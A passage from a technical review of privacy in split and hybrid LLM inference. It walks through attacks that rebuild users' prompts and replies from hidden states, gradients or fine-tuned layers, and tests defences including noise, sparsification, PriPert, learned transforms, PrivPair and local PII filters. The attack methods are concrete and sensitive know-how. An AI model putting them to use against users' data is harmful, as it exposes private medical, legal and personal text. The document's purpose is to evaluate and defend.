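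They also found that the attacker can tell when a recovery has failed. Running the recovered prompt through the model reproduces the observed hidden states almost exactly if every token is right. If one is wrong, the mismatch jumps at that position and keeps growing. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect recoveries than for correct ones. A server operator can therefore tell which reconstructions to trust without having the original text.

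Most errors were in common function words, and content words were recovered almost perfectly. Fan and Wang similarly found that medical questions were harder to protect than general ones, probably because specialist terms have distinctive embeddings. The words patients would most want to hide therefore seem to be among the easiest to recover.

### Why running more layers locally doesn't stop the attacks

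Cunningham's results suggest that moving the cut deeper into the model makes the text harder to recover. But in *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) describe an attack for which the depth of the cut makes almost no difference. They set out the method in an earlier version, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*.

The attack works because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the device's layers as a one-token prompt and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the first hidden state received. With that token fixed, the attacker tries every possible second token, then repeats the process for each later position. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a 50-token prompt needs at most 6.4 million trials, compared with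 128,000 to the power of 50 for checking every possible prompt of that length.

Even 6.4 million trials would take many hours. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a language model to suggest likely tokens first, which cuts the number of trials to about 100 per position and the total time to around two minutes. Graphics cards can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so hidden states can vary slightly between machines. The attacker therefore accepts a token if its hidden state is close enough.

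They tested 1,000 prompts at six depths, from layer 1 to layer 26. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they recovered every prompt perfectly at every depth. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the lowest recovery rate was 99.7%, at layer 26 of 32. So although rounding could make two tokens indistinguishable, it almost never did. The few errors involved oddities such as line breaks and accidentally repeated words. Most of these prompts were limited to 50 tokens, but small tests on prompts of over 200 tokens gave similar results.

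Cunningham's simple network had to learn to invert the layers, which became harder as layers were added. Thomas and colleagues only run the layers forwards, which an attacker can do at any depth. The fall from 59% to 35% therefore reflects the limits of one weak attack and is little evidence of what a server with the device's weights could recover.

Some designers had proposed shuffling the numbers in the hidden states before sending them, arguing that nobody could try all the possible orders. Thomas and colleagues broke three such schemes almost completely. Shuffling leaves the values themselves unchanged, so an attacker could, for instance, sort the shuffled numbers and those computed from a guessed prompt, then compare the two lists without finding the original order. Their alternative, Cascade, divides the prompt's tokens among several parties so that no single server sees the whole sequence.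 Cascade resisted the attacks they tried, but a user would have to find several providers and trust them not to combine their data.

Long prompts can also be recovered. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical query from the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The recovered text had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.9 out of 100. On the longest prompts in two sets of medical text, their best settings had an average F1 of about 97.

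Searches like ActInv can become unstable when they work back through many layers, because the corrections grow enormously. Dong and colleagues solve this with Token Basis Selection. The attacker builds each trial embedding from a fixed set of about 4,000 basic patterns in the embedding table and adjusts only how much of each to use. This keeps the corrections manageable.

The attack recovered none of the long prompts perfectly. In one 384-token message about a family dispute, it changed "friend" to "boyfriend" once and added some stray symbols, but the story of the writer's pregnancy, former partner and custody arguments was still easy to follow. A test that counts only perfect recoveries would record this attack as a failure.

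Dong and colleagues point out that other arrangements besides split inference also expose hidden states. For example, a company might give them to an outside auditor who monitors a model for false or unsafe answers. The auditor could recover users' prompts in the same way, despite never receiving them.

### Recovering the reply

In the three-part design, the server never receives the reply as text. But each new token goes back into the model as input, so the device runs every reply token except the last through its first layers and sends the resulting hidden state to the server, as it did for the prompt. For a prompt of n tokens and a reply of m tokens, the server receives n + m − 1 hidden states. An attack that recovers prompts can also recover nearly the whole reply.

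The server also has a more direct method in Cunningham's system, because the hidden states it computes and sends back are only two layers away from the output head. If the model is off the shelf, the server can run those two layers and the output head itself to see which token the device is most likely to pick.

In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) combine both sources. Their attacker drafts the reply by finishing the server's calculation with the published version of the last layers. A small model trained on 50 examples drafts the prompt. The attacker then adjusts both drafts until they reproduce the hidden states that the device sent, working in short stretches because long sequences are harder to search all at once.

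The tests covered three models and used financial, medical and general text. The attack scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on a combined measure for prompt and reply. It reached these scores even though the attacker had slightly outdated copies of the device's layers, which the users had fine-tuned.

Running more layers on the input side does not protect the reply from an attacker who completes the calculation. Cunningham recommends adding the same number of local layers at both ends. Five at each end would slow the system by an estimated 10% to 15%, because each extra layer adds only about 3 milliseconds per token. That is a small slowdown, but Thomas and colleagues' results suggest that the extra layers add very little protection if the server has the weights.

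### Deleting numbers and adding noise

The device could also alter the hidden states before sending them. The server continues the calculation from them, so any change that hides the prompt may also make the answer worse.

Fan and Wang first tried sparsification, which sets the smallest numbers in each hidden state to zero. On the smallest Qwen3 model, ActInv's precision was still 92.9% with half the numbers zeroed, but fell to 27.8% with 90% zeroed.

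Another test on the same model varied the number of local layers. As that number rose from two to seven, the attack's precision on general questions fell from 99.8% to 77.7%, and its recall from 98.9% to 69.8%. But half the numbers were removed throughout this test (sparsification), because the attack was otherwise too successful for differences to show. The results therefore aren't evidence that seven local layers would have this effect without sparsification.

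Sending fewer numbers to the server doesn't necessarily hide sensitive facts. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) concerns models that keep a running summary of the conversation, known as a recurrent state. In its experiments, an attacker who saw a random 0.149% of this summary could identify a private condition mentioned in the conversation without reconstructing any sentences. The attacker was right 68.8% of the time in one run and 82.8% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. The stronger of two levels of added noise reduced accuracy to about 37% to 42%, still better than guessing.

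Random noise has a similar problem in split inference. Fan and Wang tested five noise levels from 0.0001 to 1, each ten times the last. At 0.1, ActInv's precision on the smallest Qwen3 model was still 94.5%. At 1, it fell to 3.6%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, rated the answers' accuracy at 0.05 out of 4, compared with about 2 at the lower noise levels. When asked why some people enjoy being scared, the model produced a passage about whether an investment would be profitable.

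The smallest Falcon3 model did even worse. At noise level 1, its answers were also nearly worthless, yet ActInv still recovered prompts with 78.7% precision. The same amount of noise affects models differently, so a developer can't assume that a level that is safe for one model is safe for another.

Fan and Wang tested no levels between 0.1 and 1, and one in that range might offer a better compromise. Dong and colleagues' results don't make this look likely. They added noise to the embeddings of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. At a noise level of 0.01, the score fell below 40% while their attack worked almost as well as before. At 0.05, the attack failed, but the model scored no better than chance.

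They also tried deleting numbers from the hidden states at random. Even when they deleted enough to reduce the model's exam score to roughly chance, the recovered text was still fairly close in meaning to the original. Compressing the model to 4 or 8 bits per parameter had almost no effect on the attack. In these tests, the attack used a separate text generator trained to translate hidden states back into words, so it didn't require the model's weights.

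All these experiments measure whether particular attacks succeed. Adding noise with a proven epsilon limits what any attacker can learn, but here too, stronger protection makes the answers less useful.

### PriPert, which chooses what to delete

Fan and Wang's own defence, PriPert, tries to hinder the attacker as much as possible for a given amount of change. They measured how much a small error in each part of the model grows when an attacker works backwards from the hidden states to the text. The activation functions, the model's non-linear steps, barely increased the error, although they might seem the most likely to scramble the text. When Fan and Wang removed these functions, the model produced meaningless characters.

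They therefore changed the hidden states instead of the model. Before each transmission, the device estimates which numbers in the hidden states would, if deleted, most mislead someone trying to reconstruct the input. It sets those numbers to zero and sends the others unchanged. The table shows their results for general questions on the smallest Qwen3 model.

| Change to the hidden states | ActInv's precision | Accuracy of the answers (out of 4) |
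|---|---|---|
| Random noise at level 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.10 |
| Random noise at level 1 | 3.6% | 0.05 |
| Smallest 50% of numbers deleted | 92.9% | 1.51 |
| Smallest 90% deleted | 27.8% | 0.07 |
| PriPert, 50% deleted | 37.3% | 2.33 |
| PriPert, 90% deleted | 3.5% | 1.84 |

PriPert clearly beats the simpler defences here, but it makes answers less complete as well as less accurate. The judge's score for completeness fell from 2.20 with 10% of the numbers deleted to 0.96 with 90% deleted. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, deleting half the numbers lowered the accuracy of the answers from 3.85 to 2.82 and still left ActInv with 47.8% precision. On the smallest Falcon3 model, accuracy fell to 1.00 and precision was still 58.5%. PriPert also takes about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful gaming graphics card, compared with about 1 second for random noise, and would presumably take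 longer on a phone.

It's less clear that PriPert would withstand an attacker who knew about it. Fan and Wang argue that ActInv already adapts to the deleted numbers because it measures cosine distance, which they describe as insensitive to zeros, but this is only partly true. Cosine distance compares the directions of two lists of numbers, dividing by the overall size of each. The size of the attacker's trial list includes the positions the device has set to zero, so the search favours embeddings that produce small values there, even though the real prompt didn't.

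An attacker could avoid this by comparing only the numbers that PriPert keeps unchanged. Thomas and colleagues' method of trying one token at a time might work well on those. Fan and Wang tested PriPert against three older attacks, and it roughly halved the success of the two strongest. However, they left SipIt out of this comparison, although it is the closest of their baselines to Thomas and colleagues' method.

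Fan and Wang also prove that a large enough change stops an attacker from identifying a token by looking for the nearest embedding. But the proof covers only this way of choosing tokens, so it isn't a formal privacy guarantee.

A simpler problem is that the server in Fan and Wang's design produces the reply and can read it. In one of their examples, PriPert deleted 90% of the numbers, and ActInv recovered only gibberish from a question about why some people enjoy being scared by horror films while others avoid them. The model still answered correctly that some people enjoy the sensation of being scared and others find it frightening or uncomfortable, so anyone who read the answer could guess the question.

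Keeping the last layers on the device would hide the reply only from a server that couldn't run them itself. A server with the same layers could turn the altered hidden states into a useful answer whenever the device could. Cunningham's privacy argument therefore assumes that each organisation customises its local layers.

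## Whether customised local layers keep the server out

Most of the accurate attacks on split inference run text through a copy of the device's own layers, which requires those layers' weights. Cunningham says the split design critically assumes that the server doesn't have them. This assumption fails with an off-the-shelf model.

Cunningham proposes that each organisation customise its local layers to make its text harder for the server to recover. The usual way to do this is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a layer's output while the original weights stay fixed. Cunningham argues that even modest adaptation of the first two layers and the embedding table would create a private version of the model, but did not test whether this protects the text. Cunningham suspects that random changes would achieve little, since an attacker could retrain on the altered hidden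 states.

An attacker doesn't need the weights. The simple network in Cunningham's own test learned only from tokens paired with their hidden states. Holding the weights is the easiest way to produce such pairs, but a server operator with an ordinary account on the customised system could also produce them, as Luo and colleagues' attacker did. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps only if the server has no other way to get these pairs.

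### What the server knows about the local layers

| Local layers | What the server knows | What the server lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published and unchanged | Every weight | Only the user's text |
| Fine-tuned from published layers | The design and the starting weights | The changes that fine-tuning made |
| Supplied by the server's operator | Every weight it supplied | Any changes the user has made since and kept private |
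| Published layers plus a secret component | The published layers, and often the component's design and training method | The component's weights |

A model supplied by the server's operator gives the user no protection from that operator, which keeps a copy of the layers it handed out. In some training schemes, users also send their fine-tuned layers back after every round, so the operator always has nearly current weights. Because outsiders can't download the model, it may protect the user better than a published one would against someone who steals the traffic.

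Customised local layers also have to produce hidden states similar to the original model's, or the server's layers will output nonsense. This limits how far ordinary customisation can move the local layers from their published version, and an attacker can exploit that limit.

### Attacking fine-tuned layers with the published ones

In 2024, Chen, Qin and colleagues proposed in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* that fine-tuned layers stay "not too far" from the originals, meaning that fine-tuning leaves the features an attacker relies on largely unchanged. Attacks built on the published weights would therefore still work. They tested this with an attack called BiSR (Bidirectional Semi-white-box Reconstruction).

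The attacker runs ordinary text through the published version of the device's layers and trains a small network, the decoder, to turn the resulting hidden states back into tokens. The attacker then applies the decoder to the hidden states from the victim's fine-tuned layers to get a draft of the input text. To improve the draft, the attacker adjusts trial embeddings until the published layers come close to reproducing the observed hidden states, much as ActInv does with exact weights.

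If the user is fine-tuning the model, the attacker can also use the gradients that the device sends back. The attacker guesses the next token at each position, calculates the gradients those guesses would produce in the published last layers, and changes the guesses until the calculated gradients match the ones the device sent. The next tokens are the private text, so correct guesses recover it.

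Chen and colleagues attacked LLaMA2-chat-7B with its first six and last five layers on the device. They trained the decoder on news articles in which they had replaced names, dates and similar details with random alternatives. The scores below measure the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the original and the reconstruction, even if other words come between them. A perfect reconstruction scores 100.

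| Private text | Decoder trained without the published weights | Decoder trained with them | With the search added | With gradients as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News with the real names | 50.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Programming tasks | 60.3 | 65.1 | 86.9 | 92.6 |
| School maths problems | 42.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Everyday reasoning questions | 32.6 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Wikipedia articles | 47.2 | 95.9 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

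The published weights made a large difference for every kind of text except code, which is least like the news articles the decoder was trained on. Even for code, the search closed most of the gap. Only the results in the last column require gradients; the rest use only hidden states, which a server also receives when someone just asks a question.

These users had fine-tuned for at most 600 steps, so Chen and colleagues also tested heavier customisation. They first fine-tuned the device's layers on programming tasks for up to 24,000 steps, then attacked the model as it trained on everyday reasoning questions. The full attack scored 93.2 with no earlier fine-tuning and 95.1 after 24,000 steps. The decoder alone scored 80.5 and 82.6. In another test, they attacked Vicuna, a chat model that other developers had fine-tuned from LLaMA2, and the full attack scored 96.5 using only LLaMA2's published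 weights.

This is close to the protection that Cunningham proposed two years later, and it had almost no effect. But the long fine-tuning test used only one model and one set of questions. It measured how far the user's layers had moved by the overall size of the adapter's weights, which rose from 19.6 to 32.9. That size isn't a direct measure of how much the hidden states changed. The users also didn't train their layers to resist an attack, so the result applies to ordinary fine-tuning, where the user wants a better model and hopes for privacy as a by-product.

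Cunningham also suggested varying the number of local layers between sessions, so that the attacker would need a separate decoder for each depth. But Chen and colleagues found that a decoder trained at one depth also worked at others, especially nearby ones. Varying the depth would therefore probably inconvenience the attacker but not stop them.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case against relying on fine-tuning. Gu, Ye and Liu's attack recovered prompts and replies using slightly outdated copies of the users' layers. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* considers an attacker who has none of the device's weights. The attack translates hidden states into something closer to embeddings, then uses GPT2-XL, an older language model, to reconstruct the text. It scored between 38% and 75% in different settings.

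In one example, after 20 layers, the attack recovered "no i just make boats on the weekend . what else do you do ?" word for word. In another, it turned "deep sea or fresh water?" into "water borne or deep sea?", which still reveals the subject. The attack's scores are well below BiSR's, so keeping every weight secret seems to help. But the protection weakens if the server can obtain the small set of examples from the victim's model that the attack needs for training.

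### A study that found split fine-tuning private

In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, Yao and Li reach the opposite conclusion. They assume much the same attacker as Chen and colleagues do, a server that follows the protocol and knows the original weights but not how fine-tuning changed them. In their experiments, the attack almost always failed after a single step of fine-tuning.

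Yao and Li adapted UnSplit, a method for estimating both the private text and the device's current weights, to language models. It alternates between adjusting a guess at the text and a guess at the weights until the result matches the observed hidden states. They started it from the published weights. With one layer of GPT-2 on the device, it recovered 82.6% of tokens in the first training step and 0.4% in the second. For Llama 2, the figures were 36.1% and 0.9%.

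Yao and Li conclude that users can protect themselves by training on public text for the first step and switching to private text afterwards. This defence would take very little effort, but it depends on the server using UnSplit as its attack. They leave out attacks that train a decoder, arguing that the server would need text similar to the user's private data and that anyone who has such text has already breached the user's privacy.

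Chen and colleagues' results contradict this. They trained their decoder on news articles with the wrong names, and it still recovered news with the right ones at a score of 95.7. It had learned how the model represents names in general, which doesn't require training on any particular secret. Similarity between the training text and the attacked text matters somewhat. Chen and colleagues write that scores stayed above 50 when they trained and attacked on different kinds of text, but their results include a 39 for a decoder trained on code and used on news. A server operator can avoid this problem by training on a broad mix of public text.

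UnSplit's sudden failure after one step of fine-tuning also looks more like a weakness in the attack than a strength of fine-tuning. Yao and Li used a learning rate of 0.000005 when training the whole model, so one step can have changed the weights only slightly. An attacker who used the published weights unchanged would have had an almost perfect copy. UnSplit instead tries to estimate millions of weights from one batch of hidden states.

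Yao and Li's follow-up tests support this reading. They attribute much of the failure to dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some numbers to zero. When they turned dropout off, the attack recovered over 80% of GPT-2's tokens in the second step. But the attack had worked in the first step with dropout on, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. It probably makes the changed weights harder to estimate. Dropout is normally off when a model answers questions, so it wouldn't protect ordinary prompts.

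Text length had a similarly abrupt effect. The attack recovered more than 80% of tokens from GPT-2 when the text was 128 tokens long and less than 1% when it was 256. Many prompts are shorter than 128 tokens. Yao and Li also argue that different texts can produce the same hidden states, so the attacker can't tell them apart. A later theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues rules this out for real prompts, except in cases with probability zero.

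The experiments show that an attacker may fail to reconstruct the user's exact weights, but approximate weights are enough for an attack to succeed.

### A private transform that passed a simple test

A company can go beyond fine-tuning and add a component meant to disguise the text. *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (Roopa and Roopa, October 2026) reports a test of such a component on Qwen3.8-27B, an off-the-shelf model with 27 billion parameters. Roopa and Roopa work at Spinal, the company that built the component.

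The device looks up the embedding of each token, a list of 5,120 numbers. A private network with 55.6 million weights then adds a displacement to it:

Z = E + Δ

Here E is the original embedding, Δ is the displacement and Z is the vector that the device sends. The network computes the displacements from the whole prompt, so it can move the same word's embedding differently in different contexts. The server runs the unmodified model on Z and produces the reply, which it can read.

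Roopa and Roopa trained the network to keep the model's answers close to normal while pushing each vector away from its original direction. On 1,490 multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%. That net drop combines 68 correct answers that became wrong with 45 wrong answers that became correct. Most of the newly wrong answers were to questions where the model had been nearly undecided. Only 3 of its 597 most confident correct answers changed.

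One test of how much text the transform hid was to look up the nearest row in the public embedding table for each vector. On 96 short prompts kept out of training, this lookup failed to recover 59.7% of tokens. The figure fell to 30.1% on the exam questions, and to 13.0% on those of 385 tokens or more. A server could therefore read most of a long prompt without a more sophisticated attack.

Roopa and Roopa tried weaker settings of the transform to get better answers, but the share of tokens it hid fell much faster than the number of errors. At 80% strength, the transform hid 1.1% of tokens and still spoiled 48 answers.

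### Recovering the text by ignoring the altered directions

The attack that defeated the transform depends on the private network's shape. The network's final step expands 1,024 numbers into 5,120, so all the displacements lie within at most 1,024 of the 5,120 dimensions. They leave the original embedding unchanged in the other 4,096.

A three-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the embedding of "cat" is (1, 2, 1), the embedding of "dog" is (2, 2, 6), and the private network can change only the third number. It sends "cat" as (1, 2, 6). The nearest word in the table is "dog", at a distance of 1, while "cat" is 5 away, so the simple test would count the word as hidden. But an attacker who ignores the third number is left with (1, 2), which exactly matches the first two numbers of "cat".

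The attacker can find out which number to ignore by running a known word through a copy of the network. If "tree" goes in as (5, 1, 3) and comes out as (5, 1, 7), the difference is (0, 0, 4), so the third number is the one to ignore. The network leaves the first two numbers unchanged, and the attacker uses them to identify words.

In the real model, the altered directions don't line up with single entries in the list, so the attacker has to calculate them. The attacker chooses some text, runs it through a copy of the transform and subtracts E from Z to get the displacements. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, then picks out 64 of them. If V is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the attacker removes them from an intercepted vector by multiplying it by P = I − VVᵀ:

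PZ = PE + PΔ ≈ PE

The displacement almost disappears, and the attacker looks up the word nearest to what remains of the embedding. On the same 96 prompts, this recovered all 2,794 content tokens, including those the simple test had counted as hidden, without the attacker having to train anything.

Keeping the transform's weights secret did not help. Roopa and Roopa estimated the directions from one transform and used them to attack text protected by another, which they had trained with the same recipe. They recovered every content token in all 42 attacker-victim pairs they tried. An attacker who knew the recipe could therefore train a new transform instead of stealing the victim's.

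The attacker still needs a transform of the same family and a way to run it on chosen text. Roopa and Roopa consider both realistic because the transform must be on the user's device to work. The network can also add random noise, which would not be confined to the same 1,024 dimensions, but they ran their tests with the noise turned off.

They did not test this transform against an attacker who only watches ordinary traffic. They expect such an attacker to succeed, because most tokens in most prompts still decode correctly and would supply matching pairs of E and Z. However, their one attempt at such an attack, on an earlier 7-billion-parameter pilot, recovered nothing.

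Roopa and Roopa have not published the transforms, logs or analysis files, so nobody outside Spinal can repeat the experiment exactly. The basic failure is still easy to believe, because it follows from the network's shape and a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own design.

The success across all 42 pairs needs outside confirmation more. Each transform's shape guarantees that it leaves 4,096 dimensions untouched, but those dimensions can differ between transforms. Several of the paper's transforms also share a random seed or continue training from the same parent, and the paper doesn't list which ones made up the pairs. Transforms that different companies trained from scratch might have less in common.

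### PrivPair, which disguises and then repairs

Spinal's transform had to hide the text while keeping it usable by the server's unmodified model. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) try to avoid this conflict by adding a second secret component, which repairs the damage done by hiding the text. Their system, PrivPair, is designed for fine-tuning.

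The device runs the embedding lookup and the first five layers to get a hidden state, s. A small private network called the obfuscation adapter adds a learned change to it, and the device sends the result:

s′ = s + h₁(s)

The server runs its layers as usual and returns the output. A second private network, the recovery adapter, uses this output and the change h₁(s) to estimate what the server would have returned without the disguise. The device then runs the last layer and the output head. Both adapters stay on the device.

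Jin and colleagues train the two adapters together on public conversations unrelated to the private data. They train the obfuscation adapter to make the server's predictions as wrong as possible, but also penalise it for changes that the recovery adapter can't undo. During fine-tuning, the device periodically retrains both adapters for a short time so that they match the changing model.

In the tests of PrivPair, the server had every weight on the device except those of the adapters, and received updated weights after each training step. In that respect, the tests were more demanding than Chen and colleagues'. Without a defence, the BiSR attack reconstructed text from four Llama and Ministral models with scores of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. With PrivPair, BiSR's scores ranged from 0 to 0.27. The highest came from mental-health conversations, probably the most sensitive text in the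 tests. The three other attacks scored at most 0.05.

The models also learned nearly as well with PrivPair as without it. On two tasks sorting customer requests into categories, accuracy ranged from 4.5 percentage points lower to 0.9 points higher. The adapters for the smallest model took up 144 megabytes, and total training time increased by about 40%.

These results are much better than those for ordinary fine-tuning, but Jin and colleagues did not test PrivPair against an attacker who trains similar adapters. They trained BiSR's decoder on undisguised hidden states and didn't retrain it on disguised ones. They argued that retraining would require examples of text paired with disguised hidden states, which the server can't produce because the obfuscation adapter never leaves the device.

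Spinal's transform shows why that reason isn't sufficient. A server operator could use PrivPair's published method to train several pairs of adapters on public text, then train a decoder on the hidden states that these adapters disguise. If adapters trained with the same method resemble one another, the decoder might also decode the victim's disguised states.

The exact attack on Spinal's transform may not work on PrivPair. PrivPair's obfuscation adapter has no narrow step like the one that left 4,096 dimensions untouched in Spinal, so no part of the hidden state is guaranteed to survive intact. The adapter's changes might still be concentrated in a few directions, as Spinal's were. Spinal's network could have used 1,024 directions, but removing 64 was enough to recover everything.

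An operator might also obtain real examples. In Jin and colleagues' largest test, 64 devices formed eight groups, and each group shared a pair of adapters. The researchers intend this sharing only for devices that trust one another, but one dishonest or hacked device could give the operator the adapters its whole group uses. The operator might also guess parts of the private text, such as a standard form that every customer fills in. Because the operator has the weights of the first five layers, it could calculate the undisguised hidden states for those parts and compare them with what the server received.

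PrivPair might withstand all of this, but until someone tests that, its low scores mainly show that it defeats attackers who don't account for the disguise.

### Why secret weights are not a cryptographic key

An encryption key's strength depends on how unpredictable it is, and a long secret can be quite predictable. Spinal's transform has 55.6 million weights on the device, while a strong key can be as short as 128 bits, but the number of weights alone doesn't make them as hard to guess as a strong key.

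Software picks a good key at random, so every possible value is equally likely and knowing how the key was made doesn't help anyone guess it. Weights are more predictable because they come from training. Fine-tuned layers start from weights that anyone can download, and they stay close to them. A separately trained component has no public starting point, but its design, its training goal and the model it has to work with all push it towards similar solutions. In Roopa and Roopa's tests, those similarities were enough to make the individual weights irrelevant.

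An attacker also doesn't need the exact weights. Chen and colleagues recovered nearly all of the text using LLaMA2's weights, which were only close to Vicuna's. In contrast, a well-designed cipher produces gibberish if the key is wrong by a single bit.

Replacing a stolen key is easy because the software just picks a new random number. To replace stolen secret weights, the owner has to train new ones and check that the model still works. Training doesn't always take long; PrivPair's initial adapter training took 5 to 16 minutes on a powerful graphics card. But the 42 pairs suggest that new weights from the same recipe may have the same weakness as the old ones. Unlike a random key, stolen weights can also reveal some of the private data used to train them.

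The most important difference between encryption and customised layers is the evidence that the secret is hard to get around. Cryptographers design modern encryption to stay secure even if an attacker can encrypt any text they like and study the results. For many schemes, they have proved that breaking the encryption would mean solving a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve. Other schemes have survived decades of public attempts to break them. No comparable proof shows that recovering text from a customised model would require solving such a problem, and most of these designs have faced only a handful of attacks. Roopa and Roopa accordingly make no cryptographic claim for their transform.

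A designer can feed a real random key into a learned transform. OSNIP, an earlier system that Roopa and Roopa describe, does this with a different key for each user. In its developers' tests, an attacker who knew the system's weights always succeeded against a version without keys. Against the version with keys, the attacker always succeeded with the right key and never with the wrong one. This solves the problem of replacement, because the user can change the key without retraining anything. It remains unclear whether a better attacker could recover the text without the key, as Roopa and Roopa did with 64 directions and no access to the victim's weights.

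## Using a local model to filter what a cloud model sees

A designer can run the large model entirely in the cloud, instead of splitting it, and use a smaller model on the device to control what the large one receives. The small model reads the private material and sends out a subtask, an edited question, a list of probabilities or a search vector. When it sends text, the provider can read it directly, whereas recovering text from hidden states requires an inversion attack. The user's privacy then depends on what the small model leaves out.

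### Keeping whole subtasks on the device

In September 2026 the AI search company Perplexity added what it calls hybrid compute to Computer, its agent for long tasks. A large cloud model breaks the user's request into subtasks, according to *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026). Web research, planning and difficult reasoning stay in the cloud, while a model on the user's Mac handles anything involving private files. In one company demonstration, a local model revised a lawyer's brief using privileged case files while a cloud agent looked up public case law. Perplexity says only anonymised legal questions left the Mac.

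Perplexity's Privacy Gate is a classifier on the Mac that looks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It checks prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs before anything reaches the cloud, according to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026). MacStories explains that a user who gets a warning can send the flagged material to a local model or let a cloud model use it anyway. In a company, an administrator can set one policy for everyone and inspect a record of what left each device.

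The user gets a warning only about material the gate flags, so the gate's misses matter most. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* reports that the user can look over the files the gate has marked to hold back, in case it missed one. This review should catch a missed spreadsheet more often than a revealing sentence in the middle of a long prompt.

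The launch coverage relies on Perplexity's own statements and demonstrations, which don't show how often the gate misses something. Outsiders can test part of the system because Perplexity has published a classifier of this kind. The Mac version, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, has about 600 million parameters and also scores how sensitive a whole conversation is. In its published example, *pplx-pii-masking* correctly masks a name, an email address and a phone number.

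This design would leak information even if it classified names and numbers perfectly. The cloud model plans the work from the user's prompt, so the provider can see what the user is trying to do. The lawyer's questions could also give away the case even when anonymised, and Zerhoudi and colleagues warn that a query to a public legal database might reveal details of the private case behind it.

### Replacing private details with placeholders

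Many requests can't be divided this way because the private details are part of the difficult question. For these requests, a filter can edit the text instead. OpenAI illustrates its Privacy Filter, a small downloadable model, with the text "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890." The filter replaces the name, address and phone number with labels but leaves "him", so a reader still learns that the person is a man. That detail hardly matters here, but a filter also leaves any more revealing detail that it has no label for.

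*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) uses placeholders that keep the role of each detail. In its example, Alice has $1,234 in the bank, owes $1,000 in rent and wants to know how much will be left. The device sends the question with the labels BALANCE and RENT in place of the amounts. The cloud model returns an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE, and the device substitutes the real numbers to get $234.

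A small local model picks out the details to hide, following a checklist that the user can edit. Ordinary code then replaces those details with placeholders. The code keeps a permanent list of the values it has replaced and hides them whenever they reappear, so a later mistake by the local model can't expose them. When a tool returns a result, the local model summarises it and the code filters the summary before the cloud model gets it. An outside tool still receives the real details of each request it handles, because an airline, for example, needs a passenger's real name to book a seat.

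Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC with a 4-billion-parameter local model and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud. The tasks came from simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and from GAIA, a set of open-ended research questions. Three AI models listed the private items in each request. The leakage rate is the share of those items that reached the cloud word for word. The table shows the results under the strictest policy, which also covers details such as product names.

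| Filter | Airline: solved / leaked | Shop: solved / leaked | GAIA: solved / leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC | 64.0% / 15.7% | 58.5% / 16.2% | 31.7% / 20.0% |
| Pattern matching for names, numbers and similar items | 66.7% / 49.9% | 28.4% / 51.5% | 23.3% / 15.1% |
| PAPILLON, which rewrites the whole request | 54.7% / 94.4% | 39.8% / 95.5% | 35.0% / 86.7% |
| PRISM, which substitutes false values | 48.0% / 56.4% | 10.5% / 55.3% | 16.7% / 47.0% |

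PAAC leaked far less than the alternatives on the customer-service tasks. On GAIA, where more of the private items were of standard types, pattern matching leaked slightly less than PAAC, but Yuan and colleagues ran only 20 GAIA tasks.

Rewriting was the worst at hiding private details. The local model has to paraphrase the request without them while keeping enough information for the cloud model to use its tools, and a 4-billion-parameter model mostly left them in. PAPILLON might do better with a stronger local model. It also wasn't designed for tool use, so Yuan and colleagues had to adapt it.

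PRISM uses DP noise to choose its false values, and the cloud model can calculate with them. If PRISM changes Alice's balance to $1,500 and her rent to $980, the cloud model can subtract one from the other and answer $520. The device can't turn that back into the correct answer, $234. A placeholder avoids this error because the cloud model has no numbers to subtract.

PAAC also solved fewer tasks under stricter filtering. With no filtering it solved 84.7% of the airline tasks, 89.8% of the shop tasks and 58.3% of the GAIA tasks, and the strictest policy lowered these rates by between 21 and 31 percentage points. One variant solved 60% of the GAIA tasks both with no filtering and under the strictest policy. Yuan and colleagues describe PAAC's accuracy as stable when policies tighten, which is true of that variant on GAIA but not of the version in the table.

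The leakage rate counts only exact copies of listed items. Yuan and colleagues define their protection the same way and acknowledge that the labels reveal some information. Neither the definition nor the tests cover what the provider could infer from the rest of the text.

### Identifying a patient without a name

Suppose a doctor types this question: "Anna Weber came to Linden hospital in March with a new diagnosis of a rare blood disease. She is pregnant. Which treatment is safe?" A real prompt would name the disease. The filter removes "Anna Weber" and sends the rest.

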